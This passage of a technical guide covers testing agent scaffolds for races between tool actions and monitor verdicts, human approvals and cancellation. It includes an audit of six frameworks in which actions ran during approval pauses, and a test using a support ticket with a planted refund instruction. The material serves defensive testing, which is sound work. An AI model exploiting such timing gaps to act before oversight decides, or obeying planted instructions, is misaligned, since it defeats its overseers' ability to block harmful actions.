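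Randomly injected faults can hide liveness bugs, because the test usually repairs the faults too. TigerBeetle's *Simulation Testing For Liveness* (2023) describes a case where one copy of the database was missing two log entries. It kept requesting them from the other two copies in turn, but each time it happened to request the entry that copy didn't have. In the older tests, a random restart would have ended this loop before anyone noticed. TigerBeetle added a second test phase that repairs enough copies for the database to work, makes all other failures permanent, and checks that the database makes progress before a timeout.

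A refund test could do the same. After a period of random crashes, it would keep the monitor and the payment service healthy, leave one crashed worker dead, and check that every held refund gets a decision and every approved refund gets paid.

### What only an assertion inside the system can catch

Suppose the monitor in the refund example allows the refund. The payment log then shows exactly one refund, which is correct, in all ten orders of the steps. But in the four orders where a3 comes before m2, the scaffold paid before it had a decision. This fault can't be seen from the payments alone. A check on Hold finds it because it also uses the scaffold's record of the decision. A developer can therefore find late verdicts with harmless requests, without inventing forbidden ones.

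TigerBeetle makes a similar argument for checking the internal state of its database, which keeps copies of its data on several machines, called replicas. Jepsen, which tests databases from the outside through the functions available to users, found that TigerBeetle's main guarantee held up. But a majority of the replicas is enough to answer users, so the others can get stuck without users noticing. TigerBeetle therefore also checks each replica's internal state during simulation. For example, whenever a replica commits a request, the simulator compares the request's checksum (a short number computed from the data) with the one on the other replicas. A mismatch fails the test even if no user has received a wrong answer yet.

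An agent scaffold also has internal state of this kind. It might issue an approved refund correctly but leave the request in its list of pending approvals. The payments look right until somebody clicks "approve" on the leftover entry and triggers a second refund. An assertion that no committed effect is still pending would fail right after the first refund. Khan found a fault of this type while developing the gate.

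Some assertions are also useful outside tests. TigerBeetle's *A Descent Into the Vörtex* (2025) counts more than 6,000 assertions that stay enabled in production, and Jepsen's *TigerBeetle 0.16.11* describes them as a way to limit the damage from bugs. If one fails, the replica crashes, which the company prefers to continuing with wrong data. The scaffold could assert, immediately before a3, that an "allow" exists for exactly these arguments, and crash if it doesn't.

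The assertion can miss a stale verdict if the code waits between the assertion and the payment. A failed assertion must also stop the payment. In a Claude Code hook script it may not, because a failed Python assertion normally exits with code 1, which doesn't block the call by default.

### Would the test notice a broken check?

A test that has never failed may be unable to fail. TigerBeetle's *November in TigerLand* (2024) warns developers who rely on the company's simulator, the VOPR, that "silence of the VOPR doesn't guarantee total absence of bugs". Mutation testing deliberately breaks the program and reruns the tests to check whether they can detect bugs. Each broken version is called a mutant, and at least one test should fail on it.

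The starting point is a scaffold that waits for the verdict and passes all the tests. Useful mutants for it include:

| Deliberate fault | What should fail |
|---|---|
| Pay without waiting for the decision | Hold |
| Wait for the decision, then ignore a denial | Deny |
| Forget on restart which refunds have gone out | Once |
| Let a tool pay after the user has cancelled | Stop |
| Send a different amount from the approved one | Match |
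| Deny every request | The requirement that approved actions happen |

The test that expects only `ActionDenied` would miss the second fault, because the scaffold still raises the error when the monitor denies the refund. Even the check on the payment log passes if the scaffold denies every action, so each test should be paired with one in which the monitor allows the action. Deng and colleagues built their tests in such pairs, keeping the state and the action the same and changing only the decision.

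A developer can also test the oracle on hand-written traces, without running the scaffold. For the denied refund, the oracle should accept the three blocked orderings and reject the other seven. Deng and colleagues tested their diagnostic tool on recorded traces, some of which they had altered in six ways, and it correctly labelled all 120 altered traces and all 20 clean ones. They had chosen the alterations in advance, so the score shows only that the tool recognizes those faults.

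A mutant may survive because the oracle can't detect the fault, because no run reached the changed code, or because the change doesn't affect what the program does, in which case no test can catch it. Races make it especially likely that no run reached the changed code. For example, one of the five faults Khan put into the gate had no effect unless a decision and a cancellation overlapped, so tests that performed one operation at a time could not find it.

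## What happened when six agent frameworks were tested?

In July 2026, Khan tested the stop functions of six open-source agent frameworks against the conditions Hold, Deny, Once and Stop, and none met every condition that applied to it. In the most serious failure, the framework carried out a parallel action while a person was still deciding whether to approve another. This happened in all five implementations that can ask for approval before an action. It occurred on every run, regardless of timing, so testers have to search for it differently than for a race condition.

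### Six frameworks and no language model

For each test, Khan wrote the smallest workflow that could show one particular failure. Plain functions took the place of the model, which removed the randomness, and the stop function was the only thing that varied. Khan decided what would count as a violation before running anything, so each test had a yes-or-no result. The workflows covered four situations, each testing the condition in brackets:

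- One branch asks for approval while a parallel branch performs an action (Hold). The test then rejects the request (Deny).
- A function performs an action, asks for approval and gets it (Once).
- The caller cancels the run while a tool is working (Stop).
- A deadline passes while a tool is working (Stop).

The frameworks were LangGraph 1.2.7, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js 1.4.7, LlamaIndex Workflows (core version 0.14.23), Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0, OpenAI's Agents SDK 0.17.7 and CrewAI 1.15.1. Khan chose them because they run work in parallel in different ways, so that no single scheduler could explain a failure they all shared.

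| Framework | Action parallel to a pending approval | Action before the approval, after resuming | Cancelling a running tool | Deadline passes while a tool runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Runs | Happens twice | Asynchronous tool stops, tool on a worker thread still acts | Tool still acts |
| LangGraph.js | Runs | Happens twice | Tool still acts | Tool still acts |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Runs | Happens once | Tool on a worker thread still acts | No late effect |
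| Microsoft Agent Framework | Runs | Happens once | Asynchronous tool stops, tool on a worker thread still acts | Tool still acts |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Runs | Happens once | Asynchronous tool stops, tool on a worker thread still acts | Asynchronous tool stops, SDK refuses a deadline on a synchronous tool |
| CrewAI | Not comparable | Not tested | Tool still acts | Caller waits past the deadline and the effect happens |

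Each result was the same in at least three computing environments. Khan left CrewAI out of the approval tests because its human input function collects feedback after the tool has run. Khan's reason may not apply to every way of adding approvals to CrewAI, since CrewAI blocked every rejected action in the tests by Deng and colleagues.

### Why an action runs while an approval is pending

LangGraph runs a workflow in steps. In each step it runs all the functions whose inputs are ready, in parallel, and it moves on when they have all finished. According to LangChain, the company that makes LangGraph, a function requests approval by raising an exception. The exception ends that function but not the others in the same step. The program that shows the request to a person regains control only when the step is over, and by then the action running in parallel has already happened.

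A user, Chad (2025), posted a trace of this behaviour in *What is the situation of supersteps in a graph containing interrupted subgraph*. `node_1` paused for input and `node_2` ran in the same step, but the node following `node_2` ran only after Chad resumed the workflow. A forum reply called this "by design".

The other frameworks produce the same result in different ways. In LlamaIndex Workflows, functions react to events, and several can react at once. Microsoft's framework sends messages to several functions in parallel. In OpenAI's SDK, the parallel actions are tool calls that the model requests in one reply. OpenAI says the SDK checks each call's approval rule when the call is about to run, holds back the calls that need a decision, and pauses at the end of the turn. By then, the calls in the same reply that need no approval have already run.

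The effect of an approval therefore depends on which action it is attached to. If the refund tool requires its own approval, the refund waits, but an email that the model requested in the same reply still goes out. That email may promise the customer money that the reviewer is about to refuse. If the developer instead makes the approval a checkpoint for the whole workflow but puts it in a different branch from the refund, the refund goes out during the pause.

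Joshi describes a similar trade-off for the stop button in a desktop scaffold. If the scaffold checks for a stop only once per step, a tool can still start after the user presses the button. Checking before every tool start and every new model request prevents this but requires more checks.

### A thousand random workflows

To find out whether the failure depended on the hand-written examples, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them on LangGraph. Each was a tree of three to eight functions, with one approval request in a random place. One to three of the functions had effects, and the rest only read data. Khan sorted the effects by position before running the workflows.

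| Position of the effect | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the approval request, in the same step | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the approval request, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the approval request, in the same branch | 0 of 363 |

An effect's position in the workflow always predicted the result. Suppose a workflow starts with an approval request in one branch and a refund in another. The refund goes out while the workflow is paused for approval. If a developer adds an order lookup before the refund, the refund moves to the second step and waits. Removing the lookup later to save time would bring the failure back.

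An effect that waits for an answer may still run when the answer is "no". In Chad's workflow, the function after `node_2` depended only on `node_2`, so it would have run after any answer. A test should therefore reject the request and let the workflow run to its end, because a test that stops at the pause would pass this refund as safe.

The length of the pause made no difference. In a separate test on LangGraph, Khan made the pause last 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds and ran each length twenty times. The parallel action took effect during the pause in all 100 runs. One run was therefore enough to find the flaw, provided the workflow had an action running in parallel with the pause. Of the 1,271 effects in the table, 577 (45%) were in the exposed position, so testing a handful of random workflows would very probably have revealed the flaw even if no one suspected it.

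Each random workflow had only one approval request, and none had a function that waited for two branches to finish. Khan ran these workflows only on LangGraph, where the developer decides the shape of the workflow, so the evidence for the other frameworks comes from the small hand-written tests.

### Why some frameworks passed the other tests

When a person answers an approval request, LangGraph restarts the function that made the request. If that function issued a refund before asking, it issues a second one. LangChain documents this behavior, and an answer on its forum, in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, says "it's the contract". LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the request or in a separate function, or to make them safe to repeat. In all 1,000 random workflows, the asking function restarted but each completed effect happened only once, which supports the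 advice about separate functions.

Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks passed this test because they resume from a saved state that includes the results of finished work. LlamaIndex Workflows passed because it restores its record of which steps have finished, but LlamaIndex warns that a step still running when the program saved its state restarts from the beginning.

Whether cancelling a run stops a tool depends on how the developer wrote the tool. In Python, cancellation stops only asynchronous tools, as *Airlock* found for OpenAI's toolkit. A blocking tool usually runs on a separate worker thread so that it doesn't hold up the event loop. Cancellation doesn't reach that thread, so the caller sees the cancellation while the thread goes on to send the payment. In JavaScript, promises (objects that represent unfinished work) can't be interrupted. LangGraph.js therefore acknowledged the cancellation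 but the tool's effect still happened, although the same tool logic had stopped cleanly in Python. In *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, CxyZyr asked how to stop LangGraph at any moment, and the person who replied knew of no official function for it.

The frameworks differed most in how they handled deadlines. The tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a whole run, so Khan set one from outside, and the tool's action took effect after the caller had seen the timeout. CrewAI did not report the timeout until the work was done. OpenAI's SDK raises an error if a developer tries to set a time limit on a synchronous tool. The error appears while the developer is building the agent, which is much better than a refund going through late in production.

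### Two failures that do depend on timing

In a follow-up study, *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested what happens when a paused workflow receives the same approval more than once. A second approval had no effect if it came after the first had finished. But there was a race condition when several processes resumed the same paused workflow at once, and each carried out the approved action. This could happen if a manager clicks "Approve" twice and two servers each pick up one of the clicks.

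In 36 of the 40 configurations, every process performed the action, and in the other four at least 93% did. Duplicates also occurred in all ten trials with two processes on separate machines. The race is possible for about as long as the approved action takes to run. If a test uses a stand-in for the payment service that answers instantly, there is therefore very little time for the second click, and the test may pass even though the real system would pay twice.

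Khan reported the other failure on LangGraph's public issue tracker. When a function finishes, LangGraph saves its results and then a checkpoint that replaces the previous one. In one storage mode, it sent both writes to a shared pool of threads without fixing their order. When the program crashed while saving the checkpoint, one machine ran the function again and repeated its external effects, while another recovered correctly. Several other developers reproduced the duplicate effects on different operating systems. A developer whose machine recovers correctly could repeat the test for a long time without seeing the failure.

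The follow-up also covered CrewAI's recovery of saved work, which the first audit had not. According to its documentation, CrewAI would resume without repeating completed work, but version 1.15.2 repeated it.

### How often do models request such actions together?

In LangGraph, the developer can build parallel branches into the workflow, but in many agents, actions can run in parallel only if the model requests them in the same reply. Khan measured how often models do this on ten tasks. Each task offered one consequential tool, such as a money transfer, and two harmless lookups. Khan ran each task 100 times per model and counted the runs in which the model requested the consequential action together with a lookup.

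On average, GPT-4o combined the calls in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, but the rates varied widely by task. On a clean-up task, GPT-4o combined them in 75% of runs and Claude never did. On a transfer, Claude combined them in 34% of runs and GPT-4o never did.

Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama at first looked much safer, with rates near zero. Khan had accessed them through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. To check the result, Khan removed the consequential tool, leaving nothing to be careful about. The three models still never combined two lookups in 90 trials, whereas GPT-4o did in 12 of 15, so the low rates were not evidence of caution. Through another provider, the same Llama model combined the calls in 8% of usable runs, and in 90% of those on the clean-up task. Newer Gemini and DeepSeek models, accessed through their makers' services, did so in 2% and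 0%.

Khan then connected live models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause the failure.

| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 (44%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 (19%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 (9%) |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 (18%) |

Every time a model combined the calls, the action went through before the decision. GPT-4o gave similar results on LlamaIndex Workflows (121 of 300 runs) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300). When all actions were routed through SoundGate, Khan's own fix, none went through before the decision.

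These numbers depend on how Khan set up the workflow. The approval request and the consequential action were on separate branches, so the action ran before approval whenever the model requested both calls together. LangChain's documentation also describes putting the approval request inside the tool itself. With that design, the transfer would have waited for approval, and only the harmless lookup would have run early. The 18% is the rate at which these models requested both calls together on three selected tasks, in a workflow where doing so let the consequential action run without approval.

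The models are also old. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and it accounts for 62% of the early actions. The models differ so much from one another that the figures can't be applied to current models.

### Models mostly acted one step at a time

Khan also looked for the pattern in τ-bench, a public benchmark written by others in which an agent serves the customers of a shop or an airline. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on it and recorded 431 turns with tool calls. About one turn in seven contained several calls, and most of those only looked things up. None of the 71 replies that requested a consequential action combined it with a harmless lookup. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time. With only 71 replies, the result is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%.

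GPT-4o did produce a more dangerous combination, requesting two or more consequential actions at once in nine of its 52 replies of this kind. Claude never did. If only one of those actions requires approval, the others run while the reviewer is reading.

Whether a model requests two consequential actions in one reply depends heavily on the task. Khan wrote five tasks that call for two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, and GPT-4o requested both in one reply in all 500 runs. In τ-bench, the reference solutions need two or more consequential actions in 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks, but GPT-4o combined such actions far less often there. The second action often depends on the result of the first.

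Khan concludes that the failure is severe when it happens but rare in everyday use because of the models' habits. No framework enforces those habits, and a new model or a setting that encourages parallel calls could suddenly change them. Developers who rely on approvals would do better to check which of their own tasks involve two consequential actions than to trust an average rate.

### Did the frameworks ever promise a full stop?

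A maintainer could object that nobody promised to stop parallel work. Stopping it would also make agents slower, and some designs, such as the one in *Agent-First Tool API*, deliberately let it continue. Khan accepts that unrelated branches should keep running and does not claim that each gap is a bug, but argues that the stop functions lead people to expect more than they deliver.

The documentation partly supports this complaint. LangChain says that its approval function lets developers "pause graph execution at specific points", which most readers would take to mean that the whole workflow pauses. Its page on the function explains the restart in detail but doesn't mention that parallel functions finish during the pause. OpenAI writes that "the run pauses until you approve or reject it", which is true of the run as a whole, but only after the turn ends.

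The objection is stronger where the approval belongs to a single action. The approver expects the refund to wait, and it does if it is placed behind its own approval request. All 363 such effects in the random workflows waited. A refund in a neighbouring branch does not wait, and the developer could reasonably be blamed for putting the request in the wrong place, although LangChain does not warn against that placement.

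Other frameworks are more open about the behaviour or offer a choice. In an example from Agno's documentation, the agent runs one of two tools automatically while it pauses for the other. Strands Agents lets developers pause either a single tool call or the whole batch before any call in it runs, though pausing the batch means giving up the parallel work.

### Thirteen public reports, and what they leave out

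Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers for users who had met these failures. Counting only reports that described the failure directly, Khan found thirteen, from LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concerned repeated work after resuming, five concerned parallel approvals, and two concerned work that continued after cancellation. In one of the cancellation reports, a LlamaIndex function ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out. LlamaIndex passed Khan's deadline test, so a pass in the results table doesn't cover every way of writing a workflow.

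None of the thirteen users reported that an action went through while they were deciding whether to approve it, so the evidence for early actions comes entirely from Khan's own experiments. Users may not notice an early action, or may blame something else for it, but that is speculation. The five reports about parallel approvals concern a related weakness, in which the framework mixes up the answers to several pending requests. One such bug gave three simultaneous requests the same identifier, so only one of them could receive an answer. The thirteen reports can't be used to estimate how often these problems occur, because nobody knows how many workflows ran without trouble, and LangGraph's large tracker dominates the collection.

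Maintainers have acknowledged parts of the problem. A LangGraph maintainer opened an issue about functions with two pending requests. These functions run again after only one answer because LangGraph does not store which request the answer belongs to. As of July 2026, the issue was still open and listed as an enhancement. Developers had merged a partial fix for single requests, and in January 2026 they closed three bugs in the handling of parallel requests.

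No maintainer seems to have replied publicly to the audit itself, and no outside group seems to have repeated it. Other developers have reproduced the crash-related race in LangGraph, but not the early actions during an approval. An independent repetition would be valuable because Khan works alone and also offers the repair. It should cost little, since the framework tests need no model or paid service, but it would have to use newer versions. LangChain's documentation now mentions LangGraph 1.2.12, five patch releases after the one in the audit.

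## How can an agent scaffold be made repeatable enough to test?

Khan needed only one run per framework to show actions taking effect during an approval, because timing made no difference. The refund races and the LangGraph crash that repeated an action on one machine but not on another are much harder to test. For these, a developer has to choose an order of events, run the scaffold in exactly that order, and get the same result the next day on a different computer. An ordinary scaffold doesn't allow this because too much changes between runs.

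### What changes between runs

| Source of variation | Example in the refund agent | How a test controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | The model requests a refund and an email in one reply, or in two | Scripted or recorded replies |
| Speed of the model and the monitor | The verdict takes 50 milliseconds or five minutes | A delay that the test chooses |
| Task order | The agent task and the monitor's task are ready at the same moment | A scheduler that the test controls |
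| Clocks and timeouts | An approval expires while the payment is waiting | A virtual clock |
| Retries | The scaffold pauses for a random time before trying the payment again | The virtual clock and a fixed seed |
| Tool results | The shop has already refunded the order | Simulated tools with a log of commits |
| Human decisions | The reviewer approves, rejects, clicks twice or never answers | A scripted reviewer |

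In each row, the test supplies something that the scaffold normally gets from outside. *What's the big deal about Deterministic Simulation Testing?* (2024) recommends passing the clock and the random seed into the program as parameters. The program then receives the real clock in production and a simulated one in a test. The same approach works for the model, the monitor, the payment service and the reviewer. However, a single library that reads the system clock directly can make test runs differ again.

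Joshi lists some less obvious causes of differences between runs, drawn from work on a desktop scaffold. Two events can carry the same millisecond timestamp, so a test should number events instead of comparing times. Two components set to different time zones can have different dates around midnight. Joshi checks repeatability by running the same code three times and requiring the recordings to match byte for byte.

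If the random faults for all tasks come from one random number generator, a task that runs earlier takes the number another task would have received. Changing the order then also changes which payment fails, and the developer can't tell which change caused the bug. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) avoids this by computing a separate seed for each possible fault from inputs that include the task, the step number and the recovery attempt.

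### Scripting the model, the tools and the reviewer

Flow AI's *Test agents without provider calls* describes a scripted mode for the company's scaffold. The developer writes a list of tool calls, and the scaffold handles them as if they came from a model. The real tools and approval rules still run. When a call needs approval, the test supplies the response. In Flow AI's example, the test approves as soon as the request appears, which covers only one possible timing. To look for races, the test should also respond late, twice, or after the user has cancelled.

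A script should also include bad replies. Joshi points out that if a stand-in returns only complete replies, the code that handles failures never runs. If the monitor is itself a language model, its script should likewise include a crash, a timeout and an unreadable verdict, because some scaffolds let the action proceed in those cases.

Simulated tools need to keep enough state to behave consistently. For example, the simulated payment service has to keep a record of each refund in case the scaffold retries it. Strands Agents' *ToolSimulator* uses a language model to write the tools' replies, which is useful for testing how an agent handles many situations. A small in-memory database is a better choice for a race test, because a language model would reintroduce the variation that the developer is trying to remove.

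### A harness for the refund example

Waiting makes agent tests slow. Joshi placed a relay between the scaffold and its model provider and had the relay answer every request with an overload error. The scaffold sent 18 requests before giving up, which took more than four minutes in each of three runs. Joshi's other tests use a virtual clock, which moves forward only when the test moves it, so they get through minutes of retries in milliseconds.

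The following Python-like pseudocode does the same for the refund example. Times are in milliseconds, and each `yield` marks a wait.

```python
def agent(world):                   # the model has requested a refund
    yield 100                       # a1: prepare the refund
    stopped = world.stop            # a2: read the stop flag
    yield 200                       #     wait for a connection
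    if not stopped:
        world.log.append("refund")  # a3: commit

def monitor(world, delay):
    yield delay                     # m1: inspect the tool call
    world.log.append("deny")        # m2: record the verdict
    world.stop = True               #     and set the stop flag

def run(tasks, choose):
    waiting = [(0, task) for task in tasks]
    while waiting:
        now = min(time for time, task in waiting)   # jump ahead
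        ready = [item for item in waiting if item[0] == now]
        item = choose(ready)
        waiting.remove(item)
        pause = next(item[1], None)                 # run to next wait
        if pause is not None:
            waiting.append((now + pause, item[1]))

for delay in [50, 100, 200, 300, 300_000]:
    for seed in range(20):
        world = World()             # empty log, stop flag clear
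        run([agent(world), monitor(world, delay)],
            choose=Random(seed).choice)
        check(world.log)            # Hold, Deny and the rest
```

The `run` function moves the clock, without sleeping, to the earliest time at which any task can continue. If several tasks are ready then, `choose` picks one. Every run consists of the same five steps, so a verdict that arrives after five minutes takes no longer to test than one that arrives after 50 milliseconds. On a real clock, the twenty runs with the five-minute delay would take 100 minutes.

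| Monitor's delay | What the log contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | deny | Blocked |
| 100 ms | deny, or deny then refund | Blocked or ignored verdict, depending on the seed |
| 200 ms | deny, refund | Ignored verdict |
| 300 ms | deny then refund, or refund then deny | Ignored or late verdict, depending on the seed |
| 5 minutes | refund, deny | Late verdict |

At 100 and 300 milliseconds, both tasks are ready at the same time, so either can run first. Rerunning the program with the same delay and seed gives the same log. Testing every possible delay is unnecessary because the result changes only when the verdict moves past one of the agent task's steps.

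These five delays produce six of the ten orders from the refund example. A seventh, in which the monitor finishes before the agent task begins, requires a delay of zero. The remaining three require the monitor to start late, as it would if its service had a queue, so a fuller test would also choose the monitor's starting time.

The harness could also ignore the clock and let `choose` pick any waiting task. That makes all ten orders possible without choosing any delays. But in a larger scaffold it lets an approval valid for 24 hours expire before a 50-millisecond reply arrives, and the developer would waste time investigating failures that can't happen.

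### Connecting a real scaffold

A real Python scaffold runs on an event loop, which the developer can replace with one that has a virtual clock and lets the test control which task runs next. This works only if every wait is simulated. If the scaffold is waiting for a real model, the virtual loop has no other work to run, so it moves its clock straight to the timeout. The test then reports a timeout even if the model would have answered within a second.

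A test scheduler that chooses freely among ready tasks can also run them in orders that Python's own event loop never would. According to DBOS, that loop starts new tasks in the order the program created them, and only the later order depends on what the tasks do. DBOS relies on this to number the steps of a workflow. If the scheduler shuffled the starting order, it would break the numbering and report a bug that users can't encounter. The scheduler should therefore start tasks in the order they were created, unless the developer wants code that doesn't depend on that order.

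The event loop doesn't control tools that run on worker threads. Python's *Developing with asyncio* tells developers to pass work from another thread to the loop through a special function, and the operating system influences when that happens. The simplest solution is to simulate such a tool as an ordinary task. But the simulated tool has to ignore cancellation, as a worker thread does, or the test would miss the late refunds that Khan found.

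A virtual clock can hide problems. Joshi reports that unit tests passed while the installed application was wrong, partly because a virtual clock concealed a real wait. At least a few tests should therefore use real time.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Setting the real model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), doesn't make it repeatable. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Thinking Machines sent a Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. After that, 992 answers said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

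A model can give different answers to the same prompt because computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A model server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so the answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect the answer. In models that reason at length, a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

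Thinking Machines rewrote the affected operations so that batch size no longer changed their results, and all 1,000 answers became identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fastest repeatable version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. That slowdown is reasonable for testing, but the method helps only developers who run the model themselves. It also makes only the text of the reply repeatable. The reply's arrival time can still vary, which is enough to change the outcome of a race.

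### What a recording cannot test

A test can replay model replies recorded from a real run. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a tool that saves the traffic between an agent and its model provider. During replay, the tool matches each new request to a saved one and returns the saved reply within milliseconds. In Docker's example for automated testing, the recorded session approves all tool calls automatically, so it contains no human decision to test.

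*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets a developer replay part of a run and execute the rest with new code. In one of its six examples, an agent took the amount of a refund from the order number. The test replayed the model's request and ran the payment tool for real. It failed with the original tool and passed with a repaired one. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools in the six examples. The tests detected 51 of the changes, including every one that let the unsafe action through again. Tests that also replayed the tool's output detected none, because the changed code never ran. A race test therefore has to run the scaffold and its safety checks for real, even if the model's replies come from a recording.

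A recording may not fit a different order of events, because the order can change what the model reads next. Suppose the verdict came late in the recorded run, so the refund went out, the tool reported success, and the model told the customer that the money was on its way. In another order, the scaffold blocks the refund and the model receives a denial. The real model might then apologize, offer store credit or request the refund again, but the recording contains none of these replies.

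A tool that matches requests, like Docker's, has no saved reply for the denial. Chronicle returns replies in the order it recorded them. If the number of calls stays the same, it would return the message that the money is on its way, and the test would continue with a conversation that makes no sense. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that their check misses reorderings that don't change the number of calls. Chronicle also doesn't capture parallel tool calls, which are the most likely to race.

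A recording is therefore reliable until the order of events first changes the model's input. This is long enough for the refund example, where the race ends before the model's next turn. A scaffold can be designed to keep the recording reliable for longer. Joshi's scaffold stores the results of parallel tool calls in the order the model requested them, so the model reads the same text no matter which call finishes first. For the turns after the input changes, the developer can write a branching script, with one reply for a successful refund and several for a denial. One of the denial replies should request the refund again, to test whether the denial still holds.

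### Scripts, generated plans or live models?

A scripted model can show whether a scaffold can fail, but measuring how often it fails requires a live model. Khan used both in a test with a support ticket that contained a planted instruction to issue a refund. A scripted planner that always followed the instruction reliably made LangGraph issue the refund during the approval pause. Among the live models, GPT-4o requested the refund together with harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. In all 121 of those runs, the refund went out before anyone could reject it. A developer who tested only with Gemini would have missed the failure.

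Finding races with live models also takes many runs, because two unlikely things have to happen in the same run. Suppose a model requests two actions together in 2% of runs, and the events occur in a harmful order in one in ten of those. A developer would need about 1,500 live runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. With a script that always requests both actions, 29 runs are enough, and a controlled scheduler can produce the harmful order directly.

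Scripts contain only the plans their author thought of. A generator can produce many more by varying which tools the model requests, how many it requests at once, and how it responds to a denial. No current model would produce some of these plans, but this is a minor drawback because a safety check should hold whatever the model requests. Khan's 1,000 random workflows are an example, although they varied in shape and LangGraph determined the order of the steps.

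Most runs should therefore use scripts and generated plans. Live models are worth running on a small sample of delays and task orders, mainly to find plans that the scripts lack. If the test saves every model reply, the developer can turn a failing live run into a new script. That script should state the order of events instead of relying on a seed. *What's the big deal about Deterministic Simulation Testing?* explains that a seed may no longer lead to the same bug once the code has changed.

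### Tools for Python and JavaScript

Developers write most scaffolds in Python or JavaScript, which have less complete tools for controlling task order than some other languages. Long and colleagues found 40 previously unknown bugs in LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI by varying the inputs rather than the order of tasks.

Frontrun, a Python library, comes closest to what a scaffold needs. It tries different orders of asynchronous tasks, switching between them where the code waits, and reports an order that breaks a condition the developer has written. It also works with threads, and its documentation lists 46 bugs found that way in 12 libraries. By default, it ignores installed packages, so a developer has to name the agent framework for Frontrun to include it. It doesn't track data inside extensions written in C, and its documentation describes no virtual clock.

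*Deterministic Multithreaded Testing in Python with blanket* describes a library that Larry Hastings, a Python core developer, presented in 2026. The user specifies one order for the threads to run in, and blanket repeats it exactly. It can also make a lock's timeout expire immediately. This helps keep a known race from coming back, but blanket doesn't search for new races or support asyncio. Neither library is well suited to a scaffold with an asynchronous monitor and a payment tool on a worker thread.

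For JavaScript, the testing library fast-check includes a scheduler that controls the order in which asynchronous calls finish. The developer wraps the calls to the monitor, the payment service and the reviewer, and fast-check tries random orders. JavaScript fixes the order in which callbacks run once their promises are ready, so controlling when the outside calls finish covers much of the variation. The scheduler doesn't control calls that the developer forgets to wrap. Controlling time requires a separate tool, such as the fake timers in the test framework Jest, and the developer has to make the two work together.

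### Tools for other languages

The `testing/synctest` package in Go's standard library runs a test with a virtual clock. The clock moves forward only when all of the test's goroutines (Go's lightweight threads) are waiting for one another or for time to pass. A goroutine that is waiting for a real network reply stops the clock, which prevents the false timeouts described above. But the package doesn't control the order in which goroutines run. The company Polar Signals had to modify Go's runtime to control that too.

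Rust has the widest choice of tools. Loom tries every relevant order in which a small program's threads can run, while Shuttle tries random orders and can handle larger programs. Turmoil and MadSim simulate the network and the clock for programs built on tokio, Rust's most common library for asynchronous code.

*Industrial-Strength Controlled Concurrency Testing for C# Programs with Coyote* (Deligiannis, Senthilnathan and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that explores task orders in C# programs and can repeat any failure it finds. Fray does the same for threads in Java.

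| Language | Tool | What the test controls | What the developer must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Frontrun | Order of threads or asynchronous tasks | Virtual clock |
| Python | blanket | One hand-written order of threads | Control of asynchronous tasks |
| JavaScript | fast-check | Order in which wrapped calls finish | Virtual clock |
| Go | `testing/synctest` | Clock | Control of task order |
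| Rust | Loom, Shuttle | Order of threads | Simulated clock and network |
| Rust | turmoil | Clock and network | Disk faults (as of 2024) |
| Rust | MadSim | Task order, clock and network | Simulations of other services |
| C# | Coyote | Order of tasks | Simulated model and tools |
| Java | Fray | Order of threads | Simulated model and tools |

None of these tools includes a simulated model or monitor, so the developer has to write those in every language.

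### Few tools exist for agent scaffolds

As of December 2026, no published tool made for agent scaffolds seems to choose the order in which a scaffold's tasks run. The existing tools mostly inject faults. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) names several, including AgentChaos, which alters the model's responses, and ReliabilityBench, which tests agents when their tools fail. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can delay a model's response or a message between agents and mark the delay in the trace.

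Delays can change the order of events, but only indirectly. Attest's *Simulation Runtime* shows a function that adds random errors and delays to a tool, with a seed to make them repeatable. The seed fixes the length of each delay but not how long the rest of the program takes, so if two events are only a few milliseconds apart, their order may still differ between runs.

Researchers have made more progress using language models to test other software for races. *REINS* (2026) uses an agent to guide the order in which threads run in ordinary programs. The agent doesn't make every scheduling decision, because that would be impractical. The paper lists the agent's unreliable output as one of the main difficulties.

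Khan used a tool of this kind on part of an agent system. SoundGate, the gate that holds actions until somebody approves them, is a separate program written in Rust, so Khan could test it with Loom. Loom cannot test the Python and JavaScript frameworks that send their actions to the gate.

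## How does stateless model checking cover every ordering that matters?

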